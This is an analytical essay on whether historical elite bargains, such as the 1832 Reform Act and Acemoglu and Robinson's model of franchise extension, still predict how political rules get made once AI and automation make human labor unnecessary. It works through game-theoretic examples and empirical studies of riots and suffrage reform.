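# Do historical elite bargains predict how rules will be made once human labor is no longer needed?

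## The question and its terms

An elite bargain is a settlement in which the people who control a state agree on its political rules, either with one another or with a population that has mobilized against them. Much of modern representative government grew out of such settlements. People have long puzzled over why those who hold power would share it, and a common answer is that they fear strikes, riots, and soldiers who would not fire on a crowd. If artificial intelligence lets machines do most of the work and most of the fighting, ordinary people may lose their power to make refusing their demands dangerous, and the old settlements may be a poor guide to who will write the rules.

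Britain's Reform Act of 1832, which redrew constituencies and widened the franchise (the right to vote, and the set of people who hold it), is a much-used example. The prime minister, Earl Grey, set out his aims in the House of Lords on 22 November 1830, about three hours after taking office, while farm labourers were rioting in several districts. He promised to put down the disorder with "severity and vigour" and to reform Parliament modestly, and said he had never supported universal suffrage. When the Earl of Radnor protested that such a small plan would dismay the country, Grey replied, according to Hansard's *HL Deb 22 November 1830 vol 1 cc604-18*, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity for revolution."

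Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, cite that sentence to support their view that nineteenth-century elites widened the vote strategically, to prevent unrest and revolution. Osborne (2024), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, objects that they misinterpret Grey. He is right at least about the evidence, because the passage he reproduces joins words from two speeches a year apart and dates them all to 1831. Grey also invoked revolution while arguing against a peer who wanted more reform, so the sentence defends the limits of what he would concede as much as it explains why he would concede anything.

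Other evidence still supports the case for a threat. Hansard's *Parliamentary Reform Bill for England* records a later debate on the bill, in which a speaker who appears to be Grey recalled telling a peer who favoured coercion that reform was the "cheapest defence" against "any perils, foreign or domestic". Aidt (2015) found that voters who had experienced the riots first-hand turned towards pro-reform politicians in 1831.

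If the landowners of 1830 had owned machines that brought in the harvest and a mechanical police force that no crowd could frighten or win over, they would not have faced this threat. Would Grey still have introduced a bill, and on what terms? Full automation raises the same question on a much larger scale.

### Who concedes what, and to whom

An *elite* is the minority that controls the state, the means of force or most productive wealth at a given time. The definition depends on control, not birth or title, so it covers the landed peers of 1830 and would also cover the owners of a dominant AI company or the commanders of an automated army.

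A *concession* is a right, vote, transfer or limit on power that an elite grants unwillingly. A pension that rulers pay out of kindness is not a concession, and neither is a vote that a party gives to people it expects to vote for it. The statute looks the same in every case, so calling a reform a concession is a claim about motive, and historians of the franchise argue over motives. Concessions also vary in how long they last. Acemoglu and Robinson think elites gave votes and not just money because of a commitment problem: nobody believes a promise made under threat if the promiser can break it once the threat has passed.

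*Labor's leverage* is the loss that ordinary people can impose by refusing to work, fight, pay taxes or obey. It depends on how much it costs to replace them. A miner who can be replaced at no cost imposes no loss by staying home. But rioters can do damage even if nobody needs their labor, so automating factories alone would not remove that part of labor's leverage, though automating policing might.

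*Legal power* is power that the rules assign, such as a vote or a veto. *Actual power* comes from numbers, wealth, weapons or indispensability, regardless of the rules. The rioting labourers of 1830 had hardly any legal power, but they had enough actual power that Grey summoned a council to discuss their distress on his first evening as prime minister. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws a related distinction between explicit control, such as voting and consumer choice, and the implicit influence people have because economies and states cannot run without them. The paper suggests that implicit influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Implicit influence is narrower than actual power, which also includes a billionaire's money, but it is the part that automation would affect first.

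*Full automation* is the state in which machines do nearly all economic and military work more cheaply than people. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, because jobs such as harvesting crops and fighting on the ground also require physical labor. People might well keep working under full automation, but an elite would lose very little if they refused.

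Full automation is a useful limiting case because it isolates the question, but the transition to it could be long and uneven. Factories might stop needing workers decades before armies stop needing soldiers, or the reverse. An elite that needs only a tenth as many soldiers as before still depends on those soldiers to obey.

### Three kinds of precedent

People who reach for historical parallels tend to run together three rather different kinds of event.

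The bargains that come up most often are extensions of the vote, in which a legislature with a narrow franchise agrees to widen it. The people seeking the vote press from outside and don't draft the law. The unreformed Parliament, for example, wrote the Reform Act. Grey's colleague the Marquess of Lansdowne told the Lords that he could support no reform that failed to leave property and knowledge a share in the representation, and he would even say a predominant one. The franchise cases are mostly evidence about how people won a vote under the rules, which is different from gaining a hand in writing them.

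In a founding convention, such as the one in Philadelphia in 1787, delegates settle the rules themselves. They usually belong to one or more elites, and much of each delegation's influence comes from its ability to walk out. Popular unrest may lead them to agree sooner, but a convention could in principle take place without it.

In negotiated exits from authoritarian rule, such as South Africa's in the early 1990s, rulers who still command an army bargain with an opposition that cannot easily defeat them and that they cannot easily govern. Because the rulers are giving up office, they bargain for other things, such as amnesty or the safety of their property. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, a review of research on democratization, von Knebel (2026) reports that elites led or cooperated in most past transitions, and that those transitions have seldom reversed. That record is encouraging, but it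 may make negotiation look more effective than it is, because rulers probably cooperate most readily in countries where democracy had good prospects anyway.

Automation affects the three kinds of bargain to different degrees. A franchise won by riot depends on labor's leverage almost by definition. A convention of states that threaten to leave a union depends on it much less. A negotiated exit falls in between, depending on how much of the opposition's strength came from workers who could stop the economy.

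### When a precedent predicts

A past case helps predict a new one only if the cause of the old outcome is still at work. Imagine ten legislatures that each widened the franchise within a year of a general strike. If they acted out of fear of strikes, the ten cases give no reason to expect an eleventh in an economy that a strike cannot halt. If they acted because each party hoped to win the new voters' support, the cases are still relevant in such an economy. The dates and statutes would be the same under either explanation, so counting precedents cannot settle whether the pattern will continue. Each possible cause must be examined separately to determine whether it produced concessions and whether it would persist once machines do the work.

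The effect of losing one cause of reform also depends on how the causes combine. If fear of revolt and rivalry between parties were each enough to bring reform, losing one changes nothing while the other remains. If reform needed both, losing either prevents it. Von Knebel also stresses the difference between what created democracies and what has kept them going since. Democracies may have lasted because they grew richer, won more of their wars or corrected their mistakes faster than their rivals did, none of which requires anyone to still fear revolt.

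### The claim that the precedents lapse

Several writers have concluded that most of the old precedents would no longer apply under full automation. They describe broadly the same mechanism but disagree about which kind of dependence mattered, who ends up with the power, and how likely any of this is.

One version of the argument, in circulation since 2021, starts from the history of states. Dictatorship was the usual form of government for about five thousand years, and democracy became common only in the last two hundred. Trends of that length have reversed before, including the trend towards democracy in parts of ancient Greece. This is weak evidence on its own, because other trends (the spread of Christianity and Islam, or of states themselves) have lasted far longer, and nobody has a good count of how often each happens.

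Most of the argument is economic and borrows from Acemoglu and Robinson's later work. On this account, industrialization gave elites less to fear from voters. A car factory is harder to divide up than land, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad, which a landowner cannot do. Employers also had their own reasons to want the public schools that voters wanted. But industrialization also made it more dangerous to refuse people the vote, because it concentrated them in cities, armed conscripts with rifles and made production depend on supply chains that any serious disturbance could break.

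Under automation, strikes and draft resistance would lose their force, and machines might be used to suppress protest. Elites would also have more to lose from voters, because a large population living on welfare payments would have good reason to demand a bigger share, and income from owning machines would look even less like a reward for merit. Democracy would then be common only between industrialization and automation, and rare before and after. Proponents of this theory admit that it leaves many cases unexplained, but they think a major decline in democracy is more likely than not.

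What elites stand to lose by giving in usually gets too little attention. They would have more to lose than before, so restoring some threat of revolt would not restore the old balance.

Kulveit and colleagues emphasize the state's everyday needs more than rare moments of revolt. A government needs people to pay taxes, to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders, and to work as officials, who apply the law with some discretion. Even a totalitarian regime has to staff its security services. They argue that these needs pushed governments towards mass schooling and political rights, and may have done more than elections to keep states responsive. Once AI systems generate the taxable income, patrol the streets and draft the statutes, governments will no longer need people for these purposes, though elections may continue as before.

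In this account, governments automate because rival governments do, and no elite has to plot anything. Kulveit and colleagues expect that politicians, too, could lose control of decisions they formally make. If that is right, it becomes hard to describe rule-making as a bargain, because a concession requires someone who is able to grant it.

Another argument, which its proponents have called the intelligence curse since 2025, compares AI with oil. They hold that powerful organizations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can affect whether those in charge stay in charge. A rentier state lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people's work, so it has little financial reason to look after them and often neglects them. AI could be worse, because oil production needs some workers and the oil eventually runs out, which gives a ruler reason to develop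 other industries, while AI would replace the workers and keep improving.

The proponents expect autocracies to succumb, but they think democracies with strong institutions have a chance. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. The proponents therefore trust legal power much more than Kulveit and colleagues do. But they don't trust concessions that an autocrat makes under threat of revolt, since he can always go back to repression.

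In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) gives the bleakest version of the argument and is the most guarded about its odds. He describes a tail risk, which may be improbable but would be catastrophic. His central idea is that classes depend on each other. He argues that European elites gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to avoid riots and strikes, which endangered them and stopped their factories. They paid for schools and healthcare because production needed capable workers. Even a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith to feed himself and run his estate, and custom gave him obligations to them in return.

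The owner of a robot workforce would have no such ties. Carvalho imagines wealthy families who convert a car factory to make household robots, grow their own food and leave the market altogether, and with it most of the tax base. He doubts that conscience would replace those ties, because people who never meet lose the sympathy that supports a moral commitment to equality. He also thinks owners could stop depending on workers without a monopoly in AI, since cheap and widely available systems would weaken the largest companies but still make workers dispensable.

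The argument has many steps, and Carvalho acknowledges that much of it is speculation. Its weakest assumption is that the elite acts as one. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that citizens may have to rely on rivalry between elite factions, and if that rivalry persists, some faction may still want popular allies. He replies that AI could unify the interests of a narrow elite, but he presents this as a danger and does not try to show that it is the likely outcome.

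Von Knebel's method is to take each historical cause in turn and ask whether it survives automation. The review finds three causes behind the rise of democracy: economic growth that narrowed the gap between classes, the need for large armies of willing citizens, and the value of an educated workforce. Unlike the other writers, von Knebel does not include fear of revolt. Across countries, having a heavily armed citizenry correlates little with democracy. Libya had about 15 guns for every hundred people in 2007, but overthrowing Muammar al-Qaddafi still required NATO air power.

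This is a weak basis for dismissing the fear of revolt. Private guns are only one source of danger to a regime, and a poor measure of the others, because workers can hold a general strike and a regiment can change sides without them. The review itself cites work that explains reform in Britain, France, Sweden and Germany as an effort to prevent unrest.

But the disagreement affects the timing of the forecast more than its outcome. Autonomous weapons undo the precedent whether elites conceded votes because they needed conscripts or because they feared a mob. On von Knebel's account, the decisive moment comes when armies stop needing recruits, even if states still need human riot police. The review also finds some evidence against the forecast. Cheap drones may spread to groups outside the state and make revolt dangerous again, though they would also make the public less safe, and for now building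 AI is still limited by the supply of skilled people. Where democracy does fail, von Knebel thinks elites might still provide basic services to keep the population content, as the Gulf monarchies do, so people could keep their schools and clinics but lose their say over them.

A person can accept that automation would destroy labor's leverage and still reject the conclusion. Elites also make concessions to one another. In *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, Lizzeri and Persico grant that latent violence helped to widen the British franchise, but question whether it was serious enough to have done so by itself. In a democracy people already have the vote, and taking it away is harder than declining to grant it. And if machines make a society rich enough, generosity may cost an elite so little that nobody has to threaten it.

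## How a threat of revolt forces a lasting concession

Acemoglu and Robinson's model of the nineteenth-century franchise centers on the commitment problem. People who forecast the effects of automation often cite the model's conclusion, that fear of revolt produced democracy, but omit its conditions, which matter a great deal once machines do the work.

### The players and their moves

The game has two players, a rich elite that starts with all the legal power and a poor majority that has none. The poor make up a share *λ* of the population, more than half, so a poor person would cast the deciding ballot if everyone could vote. Everyone owns some of a single asset that represents land, machinery and skills combined. Each poor person owns *hᵖ* of it, each rich person owns more, and the average holding is *H*.

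The state taxes income at a single rate and pays everyone the same transfer, so money flows from rich to poor. A unit of the asset produces *A* in the open market. Its owner can also use it at home, where it is untaxed but produces only *B*. This limits the tax rate to (*A* − *B*)/*A*, because at any higher rate everyone would produce at home and the tax would raise nothing.

The poor can revolt in any year, and a revolt always succeeds. It permanently destroys part of the economy, leaving only a fraction *µ*. The elite loses everything for good and the poor divide what remains, so each poor person gets *µAH*/*λ* a year from then on. The value of *µ* changes at random from year to year. With probability *q* it is high, and revolt is worth considering. Otherwise it is zero, and nobody revolts because everyone would be left with nothing.

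Acemoglu and Robinson mention that the danger of revolt in a given year depends on how well organized the poor are and how many of them live close together in cities. They add in *A Theory of Political Transitions* (2000) that people lose less from unrest in a recession, presumably because they give up less income while they are on the streets.

At the start of each year, both sides learn whether revolt is feasible. The elite then either gives the poor the vote or keeps power and sets the tax rate. The poor see this choice and decide whether to revolt. If they have the vote and don't revolt, they set the tax rate.

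Acemoglu and Robinson assume away two problems that often make real uprisings fail. One is that people leave the fighting to others, which cannot happen in their model because the poor can deny a share of the spoils to anyone who stays at home. The other is that each person may stay at home because he expects everyone else to.

### Why the poor refuse the money

Suppose the year is dangerous and the elite offers the largest transfer that the tax ceiling allows. The poor will be better off this year, but next year will probably be quiet. If it is, the elite will have no reason to keep paying, and the poor will have no way to make it pay. In the model, this commitment problem arises even if the elite's promise was sincere.

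Extending the vote to the poor avoids the problem because they can then set the tax rate even in years without a threat of revolt, so they no longer depend on the elite's promises. This only works if the elite cannot take the vote back, which Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their model. They argue that it becomes harder to exclude people who already have votes and parties of their own, though they accept that coups happen.

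In the paper's notation, a poor person who accepts transfers in dangerous years only can expect the equivalent of this steady yearly income, where *β* is the discount factor, the weight people put on next year relative to this one:

*Bhᵖ* + (*A* − *B*)*H* − *β*(1 − *q*)(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *hᵖ*)

The first two terms are what the same person would receive every year in a democracy. The last term subtracts the transfers that the elite will not make in years without a threat of revolt. It shrinks as *q* rises, because the elite pays more often when threats are more frequent.

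The argument also needs two conditions on the size of the prize. A revolt must be worth more to the poor than a single year's transfer followed by nothing:

*µAH*/*λ* > *Ahᵖ* + (1 − *β*)(*A* − *B*)(*H* − *hᵖ*)

And democracy must be worth more to them than a revolt:

*Bhᵖ* + (*A* − *B*)*H* > *µAH*/*λ*

If the first condition fails, the elite can buy peace cheaply. If the second fails, even the vote will not prevent a revolt.

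### An example with numbers

An example economy produces 100 units a year, and nine in ten of its people are poor. Without a concession, the poor together receive 40 units. The highest tax rate that still raises money is 60 percent. At that rate, the poor keep 16 of their 40 units and receive nine tenths of the 60 collected, or 54, for a total of 70. A revolt destroys half the economy and leaves the poor with the remaining 50 units a year forever. The discount factor is 0.9.

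If the elite offers nothing in a dangerous year, the poor revolt, because a revolt gives them 50 a year and accepting gives them 40. If the elite offers the largest transfer, they get 70 this year. In each later year they get 70 if the threat has returned and 40 if it has not, which averages 40 + 30*q*, where *q* is the probability that the threat returns. With a discount factor of 0.9, this year has a tenth of the total weight and all later years have the rest. The offer is therefore worth 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × (40 + 30*q*), or 43 + 27*q* a year. This is at least the 50 from a revolt only if *q* is about 0.26 or more.

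A threat that returns once in ten years falls well short of that. The transfer is then worth less than 46 a year, so the poor reject it. They accept the vote instead, because it gives them 70 every year. The elite keeps only 30, but it prefers that to losing everything.

If the threat returns every other year, the elite can prevent a revolt with money alone, and it doesn't need to offer the maximum. Paying the poor about 18 units in each dangerous year is just enough. The elite keeps 60 units in quiet years and about 42 in dangerous ones. That is much better for it than democracy, so it holds on to power.

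So rare threats bring the vote, while frequent threats bring only transfers. Acemoglu and Robinson call this perhaps paradoxical. The poor are still worse off when their threats are rare. With a threat once in fifty years, they live on 40 for a long time before the vote arrives, and their prospects in a quiet year are worth about 45 a year. With a permanent threat, they get 50 every year. A rare threat changes the form of the concession because people who expect no second chance soon will not settle for transfers. The same reasoning would apply to a threat that is about to vanish for good.

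Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to explain why nineteenth-century Germany, with the largest socialist party in Europe, built a welfare state while Britain and France extended the vote. They acknowledge that all German men over 25 could vote after 1870, yet they count the country as undemocratic because its parliament could not appoint ministers and landlords controlled voting in the countryside. That is a reasonable judgment, but it means Germany's rulers let men vote while keeping control of the government.

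The 0.26 rises with inequality, because the poor are worse off in quiet years and would gain more by seizing the wealth of the rich. If owners could shelter so much income that no tax rate above 20 percent raised money, the vote would bring the poor only 50, the same as a revolt. If the tax ceiling were below 20 percent, giving them the vote would not prevent a revolt.

### Where the sharp line breaks down

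In Proposition 1 of the paper, a single threshold, *q**, separates the two outcomes. Acemoglu and Robinson posted a "Correction" to the paper in June 2018, and *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020), a comment on the paper in *The Journal of Politics*, identifies Proposition 1 as the part they corrected. The original equations do have a gap at that point, and the example shows where it is.

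The figure of 43 + 27*q* assumes that poor people who take the money this year will only ever be offered money again. But under the proposition, elites grant the vote whenever threats are rare. Poor people who believed this would expect the vote at the next threat and might well accept one good payment while they waited. In the example, they would do so if *q* exceeded about 0.034, or roughly one threat every thirty years. The elite would then prefer to pay and delay the vote.

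When *q* is between 0.034 and 0.26, neither policy is stable. If the poor expect to get the vote next time, the elite can prevent a revolt now with payments alone, but if they expect only payments, the elite has to grant the vote. The game still has an equilibrium in this range, but both sides must randomize. With *q* at 0.1, the elite grants the vote at about a quarter of threats and otherwise pays the maximum, and the poor revolt about three in ten times that they are offered the payment.

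The main prediction survives in a weaker form. The elite still extends the vote when threats are very rare and still offers only transfers when they are frequent. In between, the chance of the vote falls as threats become more common. But the outcome no longer switches at a single value of *q*, and the elite no longer always avoids a revolt. It therefore means little whether a real country's threats were just above or just below that value.

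The line also depends on whether each side can respond to the other's past conduct. In the main version, both sides consider only the present situation. In an appendix, Acemoglu and Robinson drop this restriction, so the elite might keep its promises in order to be believed later. Transfers are then enough to prevent revolt at somewhat lower values of *q*, but when threats are rare enough, the elite still has to extend the vote.

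A bigger problem is that the simple model does not fit its best-known case, the Reform Act of 1832. In the model, extending the vote to part of the population is useless unless it gives the poor a majority, since otherwise they still cannot set the tax rate. Yet the Act left an electorate of 813,000 and about 23 million people without a vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest, perhaps rightly, that adding a middle class to the model would allow for gradual reform. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) partly addresses the problem by showing that the logic still holds when an elite can choose any degree of representation. In that version, the more often the excluded majority is a threat, the less representation it gets. Evidence from Russia in the same paper supports this prediction but not the commitment problem that is supposed to explain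 it.

### Automating the example

Acemoglu and Robinson assume that every revolt succeeds. If a revolt instead succeeds with probability *p*, and failure leaves the poor with nothing, revolting is worth an average of 50*p* a year to them. They get 40 a year without a concession, so they gain on average from revolting only if *p* exceeds 0.8. The more they have without a concession, the surer of winning they must be before they will risk it.

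If machines take over the work until the poor receive only 5 of the 100 units, a revolt beats doing nothing as soon as *p* exceeds 0.1. The main deterrent had been the income the poor stood to lose, and most of that income is now gone.

The prize may grow as well. Acemoglu and Robinson observe that some assets, such as human capital, are harder to seize than others, and in an automated economy less of the wealth would consist of skills that can flee or refuse to cooperate. Rebels who captured machines that kept running might end up with 90 units instead of 50. (Owners might also be able to disable their machines from a distance, which would shrink the prize again.)

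| Situation | Income of the poor without a concession | Income after a successful revolt | Revolt beats no concession if *p* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before automation | 40 | 50 | 0.80 |
| Machines keep running, wages hold | 40 | 90 | 0.44 |
| Wages collapse | 5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| Wages collapse, machines keep running | 5 | 90 | 0.06 |

Machine policing works in the opposite direction because it lowers *p* itself. If automated police and soldiers cut the chance of success to one in a hundred, a revolt is not worth attempting in any of these situations. Poverty and a bigger prize make people willing to revolt at lower odds of success, but policing lowers the odds they actually face. The model cannot be used to predict which effect will be larger, because that depends on the weapons and who controls them.

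Even a revolt worth attempting may not win the vote, because the elite must also prefer conceding to fighting. Before automation, the elite always preferred to concede to such a threat, because a revolt was worth attempting only if *p* was above 0.8. Fighting would then have left the elite with less than 20 units a year on average, compared with 30 if it conceded.

After wages collapse, the elite no longer grants the vote whenever the poor are willing to revolt. The same 60 percent tax now leaves the poor with 56 and the elite with 44. If a failed revolt does no damage to the machines, an elite that fights keeps all 100 with probability 1 − *p*, so it expects 100 × (1 − *p*). It grants the vote only if *p* exceeds 0.56, although the poor are willing to revolt once *p* reaches 0.1.

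Between those two numbers, the elite can sometimes still pay the poor not to revolt. If a revolt has at most about a 20 percent chance of success, a single year's transfer is enough, because people who live on 5 units value a payment of 50 very highly. Above that, it depends on how often the threat returns. If a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success and the threat comes once in twenty years, revolting is worth 15 a year to the poor and the largest transfers are worth only about 12, so transfers will not prevent it. The elite expects 70 if it fights and 44 if it grants the vote, so it fights a war that the poor will probably lose, whereas before automation a rare but credible threat led it to grant the vote.

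Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He points out that sharing power also strengthens the opposition, which cannot promise that it won't use its new strength to demand more. A ruler may therefore refuse to share power even though refusing sets off a revolt. The example contains a mild form of this problem. Before automation, anything over 50 a year would have kept the poor peaceful, but they could not promise to stop at 51 once they had the votes to take 70.

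These results depend on how much damage the fighting does. If it destroyed half the machines no matter who won, the elite in the last case would expect only 35 from fighting and would grant the vote after all. So people who could not win a revolt might still gain a lot if they could make it destructive.

### Adding the choice to repress

Fighting a revolt is a poor substitute for preventing it, and real governments usually try to prevent one by force as well as by concessions. In *Democratization or repression?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) let the elite choose between repressing the poor, granting full democracy, and making a smaller concession, such as extending the vote only to the middle class. They note that a welfare state that is hard to reverse would work equally well in place of the limited extension of the vote.

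The model has three types of elite. A *tough* elite loses nothing by repressing. A *flexible* elite can also defeat any revolt, but it would lose more by repressing than by making the small concession. A *weak* elite cannot repress, and any revolt against it succeeds. If the poor can tell which type they face, the tough elite represses, the flexible elite makes the small concession and the weak elite grants full democracy. No revolt takes place, because the poor know they could not do better by fighting.

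When the poor can't tell a weak elite from a flexible one, a weak elite would like to pass for flexible and satisfy them with a small concession. The poor know this, so they may take any small concession as evidence of weakness and revolt. A flexible elite that expects this reaction avoids small concessions, since its worst outcome is to concede and then have to fight anyway. It chooses full democracy or repression, whichever leaves it better off. The paper opens with Machiavelli's version of this idea, that "Men must be either crushed or pampered."

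The historical support is suggestive at best. Argentina's landed elite faced uprisings led by the urban middle classes and, in 1912, chose full democratization over a bargain with the middle classes alone. Partial concessions went badly for Louis XVI, who called the Estates-General in 1789, and for the Shah of Iran in 1978. But unrest in western Europe mostly led to gradual reform, and in 1832 Britain made a limited concession to the middle classes that should have looked weak, yet no revolution followed. The model allows for both outcomes because it has a second equilibrium, in which flexible elites keep making small concessions, weak elites sometimes imitate them, and the poor sometimes revolt. The model does not determine which equilibrium a country will be in.

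The poorer people are, the less sure they need to be that the elite is weak before they respond to a small concession by revolting. In the earlier example, a successful revolt raised the income of the poor from 40 to 50 and a failed one left them with nothing. If the small concession is worth 4 units a year, they will revolt only if they put the chance that the elite is weak above 88 percent. If they live on 5 units and a successful revolt would bring them 50, the threshold drops to 18 percent because they have so little to lose. Small concessions would therefore become more dangerous to the elites that make them, just when a modest and secure income would help people most.

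Full democracy also becomes more expensive for the elite, costing it 30 units a year before automation and 51 afterwards. A flexible elite that has ruled out half measures will therefore repress even at some costs it would once have considered too high. This agrees with the paper's general finding that more unequal societies are more likely to see repression than full democratization. Machines would presumably also make repression cheaper. If they made it nearly free, every elite that owned them would be the tough type, which makes no concessions however poor its subjects become and faces no revolt because nobody expects one to succeed.

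### Losing a job and losing the power to revolt

In both models, the poor win concessions because there are many of them and because, in some years, they could take the elite's property by force. Neither model involves strikes, and the concessions do not depend on whether the elite needs the poor to produce anything. People could therefore lose their jobs and their power to revolt at different times, and it matters which they lose first.

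If factories and offices automate first, while soldiers and police are still people who might refuse to fire, mass unemployment strengthens the threat of revolt. Say a revolt has a 30 percent chance of success. Those odds were far too low to tempt people when they lived on 40 units, but they are enough once people live on 5. The elite would then have to pay, give way or fight, where it could once have ignored the poor.

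The two losses still affect each other. If unrest breaks out when people have little income to lose, permanent unemployment could turn an occasional threat of revolt into a constant one. In the model, a constant threat would tend to lead to benefits rather than the vote, because the elite would have to keep paying them even without a change in the rules. Unemployment could also weaken the threat, because workplaces are one place where people organize, and scattered people living on benefits may find it harder to act together.

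The elite's choice also depends on its need for workers, which the models leave out. An employer who crushes a revolt by killing or starving his workers has no one to run the factory afterwards. In the example, a victorious elite could keep all 100 units only because machines were producing them. Before automation, winning this way would have cost the elite much of its own income, so it had a reason to settle even with people it could beat.

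If the police automate before factories, railways and power stations do, a revolt becomes hopeless while those workplaces still need staff. Acemoglu and Robinson's mechanism would then stop working, but a general strike would still cost the elite a great deal of money.

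## Riots, strikes and the vote

Acemoglu and Robinson supported their account mainly with national histories, which other explanations often fit about as well. Economists have since tested the account with data, but they cannot observe a threat of revolution directly. They can count riots, though a country may have riots and reforms in the same years because something else, such as a bad harvest or a new political idea, caused both.

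### The Swing riots and the Reform Act

Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, got round this problem by studying the labourers' riots that were under way when Grey took office. The rioters burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an invented Captain Swing. The riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent in August 1830 and peaked in November, so they fell between the general election of 1830 and that of spring 1831. The second election was in effect a referendum on the reform bill, which Grey's Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck counted how many of 2,818 recorded riots took place within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies, and tested whether constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards reform.

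The share of seats held by reformers (Whigs and their Radical allies) rose from 43 to 57 percent in the average constituency. Each additional riot nearby was associated with a reformer share about half a percentage point higher, after controlling for past support for the Whigs, the local economy and the influence of landed patrons. In constituencies with at least two riots nearby, the reformer share was about 14 percentage points higher than in similar places with one or none.

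A third method gives a much larger figure, about 2.5 points per riot. The riots spread from Sevenoaks along the roads, so Aidt and Franck used travel time from the village to predict how many riots a place would have, then related the predicted number to the vote. This should remove the influence of local grievances. With an average of 9.5 riots per constituency, the effect comes to 24 points. This is hard to believe, because it is more than the whole rise and implies that the Whigs would have lost ground without the riots. Places far from Sevenoaks are also far from the south-east of England, and travel time predicts the riots only weakly once the calculation includes latitude and longitude. The simpler estimates are safer to rely on, and they are still large.

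The best evidence that the riots changed minds is that, other things equal, places that later saw many riots had been no more likely than others to vote Whig in 1826 or 1830.

The rioters had no vote, and the Act extended it only to people who had not rioted. Aidt and Franck think voters feared that the labourers would join forces with middle-class radicals, and backed a limited reform to keep the two groups apart.

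The election was also only one of five points at which the bill could have failed. The Commons had passed the bill's second reading in March 1831 by 302 votes to 301. The Lords rejected it that autumn. Grey resigned in May 1832, and unrest broke out in the industrial towns. The king then promised to create new peers if the Lords held out, which persuaded them to give way. Aidt and Franck do not claim to explain why the Whigs wanted reform, and they expect Parliament would eventually have reformed itself without the riots, though not in 1832.

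The evidence from the vote of March 1831, which the bill won by a majority of one, is rather different. Aidt and Franck, in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* (2019), compared how members of the same party voted according to what was happening in the areas they represented. Violence in towns made members somewhat more likely to support the bill, but rural riots made no difference. Petitions and peaceful meetings had a larger effect than violence. Self-interest also played a part, since members from counties that stood to gain seats were more likely to vote in favour.

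Burning haystacks moved voters but not their representatives, perhaps because most representatives did not live in the places they represented, especially the small rural ones, whereas voters could see the smoke. If so, fear influences people who are close to the unrest, and an elite that lives far from it may concede less.

The influence of petitions is harder to interpret. A petition does no damage, so it might sway a legislature even if nobody needs the signatories' labor. But legislators who read thousands of petitions a few months after a revolution in Paris may have taken them as a warning as well as an argument.

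The Swing riots suggest that people can still be frightening after machines have begun to replace them. Threshing by hand had given labourers work in the winter, and they smashed the machines that were taking it away. They had lost some of their leverage because their work was less needed, but they still alarmed voters, and it took troops to stop them.

### Europe and Russia

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, looked beyond Britain and used revolutions abroad to measure the threat of revolution at home. When a neighbouring king falls, both a king and his subjects learn that a revolt in their own country might succeed. The study covers 1820 to 1938, with data on the size of the electorate for 12 countries in western Europe and on the timing of reforms for 21 countries across Europe. One more revolution elsewhere was associated with a rise of about two percentage points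 in the share of men who could vote, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. With that increase in the odds, a country with a 5 percent chance of reform in an ordinary year would have a chance of about 8 percent.

In the waves of 1820, 1830 and 1848, the revolutions came before the reforms almost everywhere, so the reforms are unlikely to have caused the revolutions. It is harder to rule out that liberal ideas spreading across the continent caused both. Aidt and Jensen tried to account for this by removing whatever was common to all countries in a given year. This leaves mostly the difference between countries near a revolution and countries far from one, and the estimated effect remains but is less certain. They also controlled for the number of liberal writers each country had, at home and in exile, and the estimate changed little. Imitation may still explain part of the pattern,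 because in their analysis of timing a reform abroad also made a reform at home more likely, though it had no effect on the size of the electorate.

Aidt, Leon and colleagues, in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, report a similar result for sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007, where riots brought on by drought raised the probability of democratic change by about 17 percentage points. They also quote the economist Roger Congleton's objection that most countries had large demonstrations that led to no obvious reform. They reply that a shock brings reform only in a country that was already close to it. That may well be true, but unless somebody can identify those countries in advance, any case where reform didn't follow can be explained by saying the country wasn't close enough.

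These studies examine whether threats bring reform at all. Dower and colleagues tested the less intuitive prediction of Acemoglu and Robinson's model, that frequent threats bring less representation. In 1864 Tsar Alexander II created the *zemstva*, elected local assemblies that could levy taxes and spend them on schools and clinics. The law set how many seats landowners, townspeople and peasants had in each district. Peasants got about 41 percent of the seats on average, and a majority in only eight of 365 districts.

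Dower and colleagues counted the years between 1851 and 1863 in which each district had peasant disturbances. Peasants' share of seats was only about one percentage point lower in a district with a lot of unrest (at the 75th percentile) than in a calm one (at the 25th). But the records of unrest are patchy, so Dower and colleagues also predicted unrest from the share of serfs in the population before emancipation. The gap then grew to about ten points, with peasants getting 48.3 percent of seats in the calm district and 38.5 percent in the one with a lot of unrest.

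The correction makes the estimated effect ten times larger, so the result depends heavily on whether the correction is sound. It assumes that serfdom affected the allocation of seats only through unrest, but officials might have distrusted former serfs for other reasons. Dower and colleagues found little sign of that in the historical record, and they got similar results when they predicted unrest from religious divisions instead, though these are a weaker predictor. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size is very uncertain.

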